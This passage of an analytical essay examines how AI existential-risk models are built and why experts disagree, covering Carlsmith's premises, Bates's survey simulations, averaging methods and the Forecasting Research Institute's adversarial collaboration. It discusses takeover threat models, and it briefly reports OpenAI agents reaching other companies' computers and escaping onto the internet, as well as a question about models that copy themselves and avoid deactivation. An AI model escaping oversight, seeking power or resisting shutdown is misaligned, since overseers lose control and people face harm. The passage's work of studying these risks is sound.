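To represent these objections, a risk model would need to include adoption, regulation and organisational change between an AI system's abilities and its influence, as well as defences that can work after alignment has failed. An expert could try to account for these by giving a low probability to Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power. But readers couldn't tell from that number that experts disagree about whether AI has to go through human institutions at all.

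Suppose power-seeking systems already exist and have done serious damage. If they can use only the roles that people give them, say they have a 2% chance of disempowering humanity. If they can get round people and institutions altogether, say they have a 50% chance. Write q for the probability that they can get round them. Then

P(disempowerment) = (1 − q) × 2% + q × 50%

An expert who puts q at 5% answers 4.4%, and one who puts it at 80% answers 40.4%. If better institutions halve the 2%, the first expert's answer falls by more than a fifth, to 3.45%, while the second's falls only to 40.2%. They disagree about whether resilience is worth funding, and a single number for premise 5 doesn't show why.

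The incidents at OpenAI are some evidence that AI agents can gain access without being adopted, since that is how those agents reached other companies' computers. But breaking into a company's computers is much easier than escaping every human constraint.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. The example with q suggests one reason. The average of 4.4% and 40.4% is 22.4%, but neither expert expects a world in which that figure would be right.

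### Collapse without a takeover

Some critics think the standard story describes the wrong disaster. Vredenburgh's objection about slow harm drew on *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024), which calls the usual story "decisive". In that story, an abrupt, large-scale event, normally caused by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. The "accumulative" alternative is the slow build-up that Vredenburgh described, ending in a collapse from which society never recovers.

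Kasirzadeh gives an example set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices give criminals a way into people's lives, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and people have lost so much trust that attempts to restore order fail. Governments are too busy with trouble at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

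Kasirzadeh describes a slow decline that ends in much the same place as Carlsmith's story, with permanent ruin. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, which would seem to rule out a slow decline by definition, but the two stories differ mainly in how humanity reaches ruin. In Kasirzadeh's, no AI system has to seek power and humanity need not lose control to one, so the catastrophe can happen even if premises 4 and 5 are false. A model that requires those premises therefore omits a route if its final outcome is existential catastrophe, and estimates the wrong outcome if it ends in an AI takeover.

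Kasirzadeh describes a route to catastrophe that includes feedback, as when surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance. The route also includes variables that gradually get worse, such as society's resilience, and a chain of yes-or-no steps cannot represent them. Adding one more branch to the graph would therefore not fully capture the route.

The effect can be large. Suppose society has a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable collapse each year. Over fifty years, the total chance is 4.9%. If the small harms from AI double the yearly chance every decade, so that it reaches 1.6% in the fifth, the total is 27%. Neither calculation assumes any power-seeking by an AI system.

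These numbers are only illustrative, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the accumulative story, which shows how a collapse could happen but not that one is likely. The hardest part to believe is that the collapse would be permanent, since past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and notes that COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that shocks spread, but most of those economies recovered, so it gives less support to the claim that the damage would last.

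A low answer can't express this objection, because the objection implies a higher total risk. Someone who fears a slow collapse could sincerely answer 0.1% to premise 4 while believing that AI has a 15% chance of ruining humanity, and her completed form would look like Thorstad's.

### Whether the argument deserves a number

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier objected to putting precise numbers on the risk, at least when governments will act on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify such a number to a skeptic. One way is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine the two for asteroids, counting thousands of small impacts and using physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method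 works for AI, so forecasters can only guess.

People who take an outside view have to decide which past cases to compare AI to. They have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from these cases whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The choice of cases can also change the risk estimate enormously. Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which might suggest an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 per century. Looking at how other animals fared when humans arrived gives a much higher number.

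Forecasters face the same difficulty with more ordinary events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that one could treat a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. But people have at least seen several examples of each.

In a 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters if they had to choose, because trained forecasters have tended to beat subject experts in past research. But they regard both figures as guesses. In their reading of the tournament report, the forecasters mostly speculated about what a superintelligence might do. For example, it might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity, or it might look for resources in space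 and leave humans alone.

A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because it is weak evidence of how well someone judges very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only 1% of the questions. On those, it worsens the second forecaster's score by an average of about 0.01 under a common logarithmic scoring rule. The average difference over all questions is therefore about 0.0001, which is tiny compared with the variation in scores due to luck. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts, or around a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score.

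Those figures apply when the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions are enough under either rule. That is still far more than anyone will answer, so the conclusion holds.

Skepticism about forecasts of existential risk does not fully support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. A reader objected in the comments that people who distrust all such forecasts can't be confident of this one either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is about how governments should act and gives no reason to think the risk is low.

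Another comment is closer to a structural objection. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much an attempt would help. AI has no equivalent starting point, because it wouldn't exist without human activity and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. An expert's probability of catastrophe is hard to use unless she says what she assumes people will do about it. A better graph would include people's responses to the danger.

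An expert can also think that one step is too speculative to estimate. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than us by 2030 "baseless". She says nobody can specify what a machine would have to do to build a machine smarter than people. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that her argument would rule out predicting almost any invention, because nobody can completely describe an invention before someone has made it. Even if Hattiangadi is right that the claim has no basis, that doesn't make 0.1% a better estimate of its probability than 50%.

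In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts how people build the case for catastrophe. He argues that a small, clever community has spent years on arguments for the danger, while most people who find the idea silly do something else. The case can therefore look stronger than it is, even to a fair-minded reader.

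Sempere also grew tired of a pattern in conversations about AI. Somebody gives a reason why AI might not cause a catastrophe, and somebody else offers a rebuttal, good or bad, then treats the doubt as gone and returns to near certainty of catastrophe. Suppose there are ten independent doubts, any one of which would mean no catastrophe if it were right, and after hearing the rebuttals you still give each a 10% chance of being right. There is then a 65% chance that at least one is right. A defender of Soares asked Sempere for an example of a bad rebuttal, and whether he was claiming that Soares assigned the maximum probability to doom. The calculation also shares a weakness with survival stories, since someone can make the danger look small by listing more doubts.

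Sempere is a moderate skeptic who put the chance of doom at around 10% and objected mainly to figures like 80%. He suggested that his own forecasting group add a question about whether a model's concepts are sound enough to support a chain of reasoning, and another about the risk if they aren't. These questions would sit above every premise in the graph. Lowering the probability of one premise could produce the same total, but there would be no reason to choose that premise over another.

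### Reading an answer of 0.1%

Carlsmith's model multiplies an expert's answers on six premises, so the expert can in effect veto the conclusion with one very low answer. An answer of 0.1% keeps the total at or below 0.1%, whatever the other five answers are. A tiny total doesn't require a veto, though, since six answers of 7.6% each would also give Thorstad's one in five million.

Suppose five experts all assign 0.1% to premise 4, which requires both unintended power-seeking and over $1 trillion of damage. If they copy Carlsmith's other answers, each expert's total on the form is 0.008%.

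| Why she answers 0.1% | What she believes the total risk is | Has she estimated premise 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives capable systems values that rule out seizing power | 0.008% | Yes |
| Many systems will try, but institutions will stop them before they do much damage | 0.008% | Yes, but the number hides the attempts |
| AI will wear society down without seeking power | 15% | Yes, but her risk comes from elsewhere |
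| Predictions of doom have a terrible record | 0.1% | No, she could have used any premise |
| Nobody can justify a number | She won't say | No |

The expert who relies on past predictions has also misreported her own view. She believes the total is 0.1%, but she entered that figure in one slot, which made her recorded total about thirteen times lower. She would have had to enter about 1.3% in that slot to get a total of 0.1%.

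An answer of 0.1% for premise 4 is a parametric claim only if something about that step makes the expert think it so unlikely. One way to check is to ask her what her answer would be if safety tests had shown that the most capable AI systems routinely hide plans to seize computing power. If she raises it to 30%, she was probably estimating premise 4. If she stays at 0.1%, she may have a good reason, such as great confidence that institutions would stop these systems. But if she has no reason that concerns power-seeking or the damage it could do, she is rejecting the model, and a low number is the only way the form lets her do that.

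## How time order, shared causes and uncertainty change the estimate

Structural objections matter most in practice when a different structure gives a noticeably different total from much the same answers. In 2022 hardly anyone had checked whether this happens. Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), searched AI risk forums for models with a probability at every step and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews that put new numbers into Carlsmith's model without significantly changing its structure.

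Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, then surveyed 42 people using a modified version of Carlsmith's questions. The survey assumed that AI would be invented and separated catastrophes caused by an AI system outside human control from those caused by deliberate misuse. The answers are too old to be a current forecast, but they are still useful for comparing model structures because nearly the same answers are used in each calculation.

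### A race between alignment and catastrophe

In 2023 Bates added the time order that Carlsmith's model leaves out, by modeling which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. Whichever happens first rules out the others. If humanity is already extinct, AI can't destroy it, and Bates assumes that a solution to alignment eliminates the risk of losing control.

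Most of the inputs come from the survey, and those for unrelated catastrophes come from published estimates. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if one happened, between 2054 and 2057 (depending on how Bates asked), and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always put the solution a few years after the catastrophe. But respondents disagreed widely about dates, and about a fifth expected the solution to come first.

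The simulation runs thousands of times. In each run, each step towards catastrophe happens with a fixed probability, the average from the survey, and the computer picks the time between steps at random from the respondents' answers. It then works out which outcome came first. Bates kept the probabilities fixed so that any change in the result would come from the structure. Including the race between outcomes lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of about a third.

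For example, suppose the catastrophe is due in 2045, 2055 or 2065, with equal chances, and the solution in 2050, 2060 or 2070, also with equal chances. The median date for the solution is five years after the median date for the catastrophe, but the solution still comes first in three of the nine equally likely pairs of dates, so it prevents a third of the catastrophes.

Part of the fall in Bates's result is not reassuring, because it comes from nuclear war and other disasters happening before AI can cause one. Because the model includes dates, it can also estimate the effect of delaying AI. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to solve alignment.

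Bates acknowledges several weaknesses. The survey was the work of a hobbyist with no particular expertise in survey design, and respondents understood "alignment" in different ways. The model treats alignment as a problem that somebody solves once, in a single step, and assumes that time limits progress, though the limit might be money or expertise. It also leaves out how governments might respond to the danger. In a side experiment, Bates also counted a reliable test for misalignment as a solution, provided it came before anyone had handed power to AI. This moved much more probability from catastrophe to safety, but Bates kept it out of the main results for lack of confidence in the technical details.

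How far the estimate falls also depends on how the simulation picks dates. It can pair one person's date for the catastrophe with another's date for the solution, which mixes people who expect everything soon with people who expect everything late. If it used each respondent's own pair of dates, the solution would come first for only about a fifth of them. That would cut the estimate from 9.8% to about 7.8%, before allowing for unrelated catastrophes.

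Adding the race may also count timing twice. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to disempower humanity permanently, given the earlier steps. Someone who expected researchers to solve alignment in time could already have lowered her answer for that reason, and adding the race would lower it again. Accurate conditional probabilities already allow for timing, so adding the race corrects the estimate only if respondents forgot about timing when they answered, and we can't tell from the survey how many did.

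### When one cause drives several steps

A shared cause can change the total far more than time order did here. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, perhaps one where governments and companies handle AI badly, or a safe one. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 10% chance in the safe one. Within either world, the steps are independent.

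Every step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true chance that all six happen is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

which is 17 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the dangerous worlds, where six steps in a row are fairly likely.

An expert who properly conditions each answer on the earlier steps still gets the right total from a stage model, as in the two-step example of hard and easy alignment. The chance that the world is dangerous rises from 50% to 90% after the first step has happened, and to nearly 99% after the second. The last column of the table shows an expert who notices this but moves only half as far from 50% as she should.

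| Step | Chance overall | Correct answer, given that all earlier steps happened | Answer after moving half as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 66% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 6 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| All six | 1.6% | 26.6% | 7.9% |

Even the person who moves halfway ends up with less than a third of the true figure.

People might give incorrect answers for several reasons. They may never have thought of the shared cause. Soares and Carlsmith, for instance, disagreed about how strongly the later stages are correlated. People may also take "given that the first three steps happened" to mean that they should imagine those events in the world they already expect, without asking what kind of world would produce them. And experts might think about computer chips for one step and governments for another, without considering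 how success or failure at the first should change their estimate for the second.

The survey also asked respondents for the total directly, which provides a rough check. Bates reports an average direct answer of 23.2%, while the averages for the six steps multiply to 18.7%. Among the fourteen respondents who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Too little updating would produce gaps in this direction, but these gaps are small compared with a factor of 17. That is mildly reassuring, although people may have based their direct answers partly on their answers for the six steps.

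A shared cause can also lower the risk. Suppose that in half of possible worlds alignment is obviously hard, so developers are careful. In those worlds, misaligned systems have a 90% chance of existing and, if they exist, a 10% chance of being deployed. In the other half, alignment looks easy and developers are careless, so the two figures are reversed. Each step again has a 50% chance when averaged across the two halves, but the chance of both is 9%, not the 25% that multiplying the averages gives. An analyst therefore can't correct for shared causes just by raising the total. Carlsmith's remedy, making the shared cause a separate premise, works whether the shared cause raises or lowers the risk.

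### How "Dissolving AI Risk" reached 1.6%

The shared-cause example uses uncertainty about which world we live in, whereas *'Dissolving' AI Risk* deals with uncertainty about the answers themselves and treats the answers to different questions as independent. Its headline estimate for an out-of-control AI catastrophe, assuming AI is invented, is 1.6%.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations when there should apparently be many. Estimates of their number multiply several very uncertain factors. Sandberg and his colleagues built thousands of artificial estimates by picking one published value for each factor, and checked how often the result was close to zero.

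Bates did the same with the survey, generating 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, the computer picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, then multiplied the six answers together. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty were 50% or more.

Low forecasts are common because the answers are multiplied together, so one very low answer can make the total very low. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people overestimate the risk because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

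The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran for challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Why the median falls and the mean does not

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* combines many people's answers, which makes it hard to see the effect of uncertainty alone. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* isolates that effect by using only Carlsmith's answers and adding second-order uncertainty, a probability distribution over what each probability should be. This lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75%, as mentioned earlier, but barely changes the mean.

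The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let x and y be two uncertain probabilities, and write E for the mean. Their covariance measures how much they tend to be high or low together, and its definition is

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y], so

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero, and the mean of the product is simply the product of the means. The same reasoning extends to six steps by multiplying in one at a time. Making each answer more uncertain without changing its mean therefore leaves the mean total exactly where it was. (The mean in the MTAIR version slips slightly because the model holds each answer's median fixed, not its mean.)

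Suppose the probabilities of two steps are independent, and each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Their product then has four equally likely values: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if both probabilities were known to be 50%. Compared with that 25%, uncertainty makes three of the values smaller and one much larger.

A survival-condition model reverses the effect on the median. If the same two numbers are the chances of meeting two conditions for survival, the products are chances of survival, and the risk is 99%, 91%, 91% or 19%.

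| Two questions, each with a mean answer of 50% | Risk in a stage model | Risk in a survival-condition model |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers certain | 25% | 75% |
| Answers uncertain and independent: median | 9% | 91% |
| Answers uncertain and independent: mean | 25% | 75% |
| Answers uncertain, but both high or both low: mean | 41% | 59% |

Someone who reports medians can thus make uncertainty look reassuring or alarming just by choosing which outcome requires every condition to hold. The means don't change in this way, but they do change in the last row, where a shared cause adds a covariance of 16 percentage points to the product. This raises the risk in the stage model and lowers it in the survival-condition model.

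### Which figure a decision needs

For a decision that has to be made now, the relevant figure is the mean risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the overall chance of catastrophe is the average, 18%. The MTAIR team make the same point about decisions based on expected value, and explain why the Fermi paradox is different. If a coin flip decided whether our galaxy contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the mean would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that we were alone. The paradox concerns the chance that the number is zero, so the low results matter separately from the mean. With AI, the uncertain number is itself a probability of catastrophe, so its mean is the overall chance of catastrophe.

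The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, not an ordinary mean or a median. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. To average n forecasts this way, one multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Some forecasters prefer this method for pooling several people's estimates of the same event, but relying on it can lead to bad decisions.

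A commenter on the forum version of the essay showed this with a bet that you win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If you win $80 or lose $20, the bet is worth $5 on average. If you use the geometric mean of odds instead, you get a chance of about 9%, and the same bet appears to lose $11 on average.

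Bates replied that either kind of average was defensible, and that the main point was the whole distribution. The distribution can matter when there is time to learn more. Suppose the risk is 1% in four-fifths of possible worlds and 46% in the rest, so that the mean is 10%. A precaution eliminates the risk but does harm equal to 5 percentage points of risk. Taking it in every world gives a net gain of 5 points. If research first showed which world we are in, we would take the precaution only in the dangerous one, for an average gain of 8.2 points. If the risk were 10% in every world, the research would add nothing to the gain.

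This supports Bates's advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, but only if the spread of answers reflects something research could discover. Another commenter pointed out that two people can both answer 50% for very different reasons. One might believe that our fate depends on something like a coin flip in 2040, while the other might think alignment is equally likely to be very easy or almost impossible. Both give the same answer in the survey, so the spread of answers measures disagreement between people, not variation between possible worlds. That undermines the claim that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

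### One survey, several totals

In the discussion under the essay, readers asked Bates to calculate the result in other ways. The replies and the published figures show how much the result depends on the method of calculation.

| What to do with the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the direct estimates of the total | 23.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
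| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Take the mean for each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Build artificial forecasts, then take the mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Build artificial forecasts, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The two results of 9.7% agree, as the algebra predicts, because the artificial forecasts pick their answers independently. The result of 17.3% is higher mainly because each pessimist's answers stay together. The covariance adds about 7.6 percentage points, although missing answers may account for some of the gap. Bates had tested the answers for correlation and thought it reasonable to assume independence, but accepted that this assumption might be cutting the result by about half.

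The race model starts from 9.8%, which is very close to the product of the simple means. Using a different kind of average for each question raises the estimate to 18.7%, a larger change than adding the race made.

The headline estimate of 1.6% also depends on a few extreme answers. When a reader suggested removing outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, and the estimate rose to about 7%. Low answers had more influence than high ones because multiplying a forecast by 1% divides it by a hundred, while multiplying it by 99% hardly changes it.

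### The objection about structure

A critic on the forum raised the more basic objection that Bates had explored uncertainty about the numbers but not about the model. He expected the same survey and method to give a far higher risk if applied to a model in which survival requires many things to go right. He thought that result would be just as misleading, and that a serious estimate would have to include both kinds of model.

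The essay included one small structural test, which merged some of Carlsmith's steps to leave four. Very low forecasts became rarer, but the headline result hardly changed. The test couldn't address the critic's objection, because catastrophe in a shorter stage model still depends on every step happening.

Bates replied that there was a very good case for studying structural uncertainty, but that it needed its own essay because this one had treated the structure as fixed. The critic said that, if so, the essay's conclusions were too strong. Bates agreed to narrow two of them to the kind of catastrophe in the survey, but didn't accept that other structures would necessarily raise the risk. For example, a model with more routes might assign more probability to deliberate misuse of AI and so leave less for a loss of control.

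Bates's follow-up, the race model, allowed something outside Carlsmith's chain to prevent a catastrophe. But it still required every step in the chain to happen, so it didn't test the survival-condition model the critic had in mind.

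## Studies of whether disagreement is about numbers or about causes

Researchers have to study the experts to find out whether they disagree about structure, because the arithmetic of risk models doesn't show it. If the dispute is parametric, a few well-chosen questions should account for most of the gap between two camps, and people who come to agree on the answers should end up with similar overall risk estimates. People with a structural dispute can agree on the answers and still have very different estimates, because they disagree about what the answers imply.

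In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues invent a dispute that one question would settle. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so by 2030 they will nearly agree whether or not it happens.

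Now suppose Alice also gives the growth a 44% chance, but thinks it has nothing to do with extinction. She will stay at 1% whether or not the growth happens, while Bob will move to either 90% or below 1%. On average they will be as far apart as they are today.

### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had already seen discussion do little to change people's minds in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. AI experts still ended with much higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and for a wider class of AI catastrophes it was 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about AI developments in the next few years, which is some evidence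 that they did not differ mainly over the pace of progress.

Critics replied that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, and that many of the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for concern. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, with moderators, to find evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants whom it expected to give a probability above 10%, starting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

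The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp, where the two had to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

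| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each camp for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other camp had written itself, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either.

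### How much one question could settle

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them about events before 2030. They turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an AI catastrophe if it was. Write C for a yes and U for the catastrophe. The researchers worked out the remaining number themselves:

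P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

They then scored each question in two ways. The "value of information" is how much one person should expect the answer to change her estimate. The "value of discrimination" is how much closer the answer should bring two people's estimates. The researchers calculated this second score for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

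The question that most reduced disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The table shows the median pair, using the report's aliases.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
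|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael. To calculate the expected gap, the researchers gave a yes a probability of 22%, a compromise between Blake's figure and Yael's. They report that the gap should shrink by about 5%, to 21.5 points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points, and the difference is probably due to the report's use of a logarithmic scale to measure disagreement. Nearly all of the expected convergence comes from Yael becoming less worried if the dangerous abilities don't appear.

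A little algebra shows what this score picks up. Write q for the compromise probability. The expected change in the gap is

(q − 31.5%) × (30.5 − 19.4) − (q − 15%) × (0.22 − 0.196)

which is about −1 point when q is 22%. If Blake and Yael had given a yes the same probability, q would equal both of their answers and the expected change would be zero. On this simple measure, then, a question can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. The best score of 5% suggests that very little of the dispute is about whether particular events will happen by 2030.

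That isn't enough to show that the rest of the disagreement is structural. People might agree on the structure and disagree about parameters that nobody can check until 2060. Several questions together might also close much of the gap. Fourteen independent questions that each closed 5% of it would close about half. But the researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several answers at once, and most of the other questions scored much lower. The next best, about a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, would close under 3%.

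The skeptics' low estimates also limit the scores. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%.

The conditional forecasts are not very reliable. One question concerned two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate of 25%. Concerned participants also mostly expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, but several lowered them within weeks because of policymakers' attention to AI.

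### Where the two camps agreed

The first step in Carlsmith's model is whether powerful AI becomes possible, and the two camps gave nearly the same answer to a similar question. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Disagreement about this step therefore explains almost none of the gap between their final estimates. If a catastrophe requires such AI, those estimates imply a risk, once it exists, of roughly 0.13% for the median skeptic and 23% for the median concerned participant.

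Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. One such event was the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI. Both camps were split, with the concerned participants dividing six to five, so even people with similar overall risk estimates disagreed about whether such growth would be evidence of higher or lower risk.

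One participant, Teshi, described a structural difference between the two groups. Skeptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, which Teshi called "default-success" reasoning, while concerned participants tend to list what must go right for humanity to survive, or "default-failure". Carlsmith and Soares have the same dispute, which the participants had spent weeks trying to resolve.

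Other results suggest that some of the disagreement is about timing and how the outcome is defined. FRI asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which added the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

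The skeptics and the concerned group hardly differ on how likely AI is to cause serious trouble over a thousand years, but the skeptics expect it later and think it much less likely to kill everyone. They expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expects this in 2045.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the camps differ partly in their long-term expectations, including how quickly AI will surpass people in everything that matters, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, and how well society will respond. They also see an underlying difference in worldview. The skeptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants start from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Discussion gave neither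 side much new evidence about AI, so the researchers are not surprised that these different starting points persisted.

### Whether progress in AI brought the camps together

AI progress since 2022 allows a partial check of the tournament's forecasts. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

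FRI examined 38 of the tournament's questions, on AI and other subjects, that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI, so the results give little reason to put more trust in either group's forecasts about 2100. Both groups now have reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but the 2023 results suggest that this alone wouldn't end their disagreement, because they already agreed that powerful AI was coming.

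The METR question gives a rough idea of how evidence of danger would change forecasts. The OpenAI agents that escaped onto the internet in 2026 showed some of the behaviour it describes, but the question asks about a fuller set of abilities and requires an evaluator's verdict. If an evaluator found those abilities, the median skeptic of 2023 would have moved from 0.1% to 1%, and the median concerned participant would have been at 25%. The ratio between them would shrink from 250 to 25, but the gap in percentage points would hardly change, so whether they converged depends on the measure. These figures are participants' predictions about their own future opinions, and testing them would require asking the same 22 people again.

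### What people argue about in interviews

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses evidence from public debate, from people who never agreed to take part in a study. It analyses interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from AI. The paper was first published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026.

They used three large language models to summarise what each guest said about AI and break it into conclusions and premises, including premises the guest left unsaid. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. They then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different guest, and judged 82% of the 9,182 pairs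 to be contradictory. They searched the contradictory pairs for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the others were settled.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | About 4% | About 5.5% |

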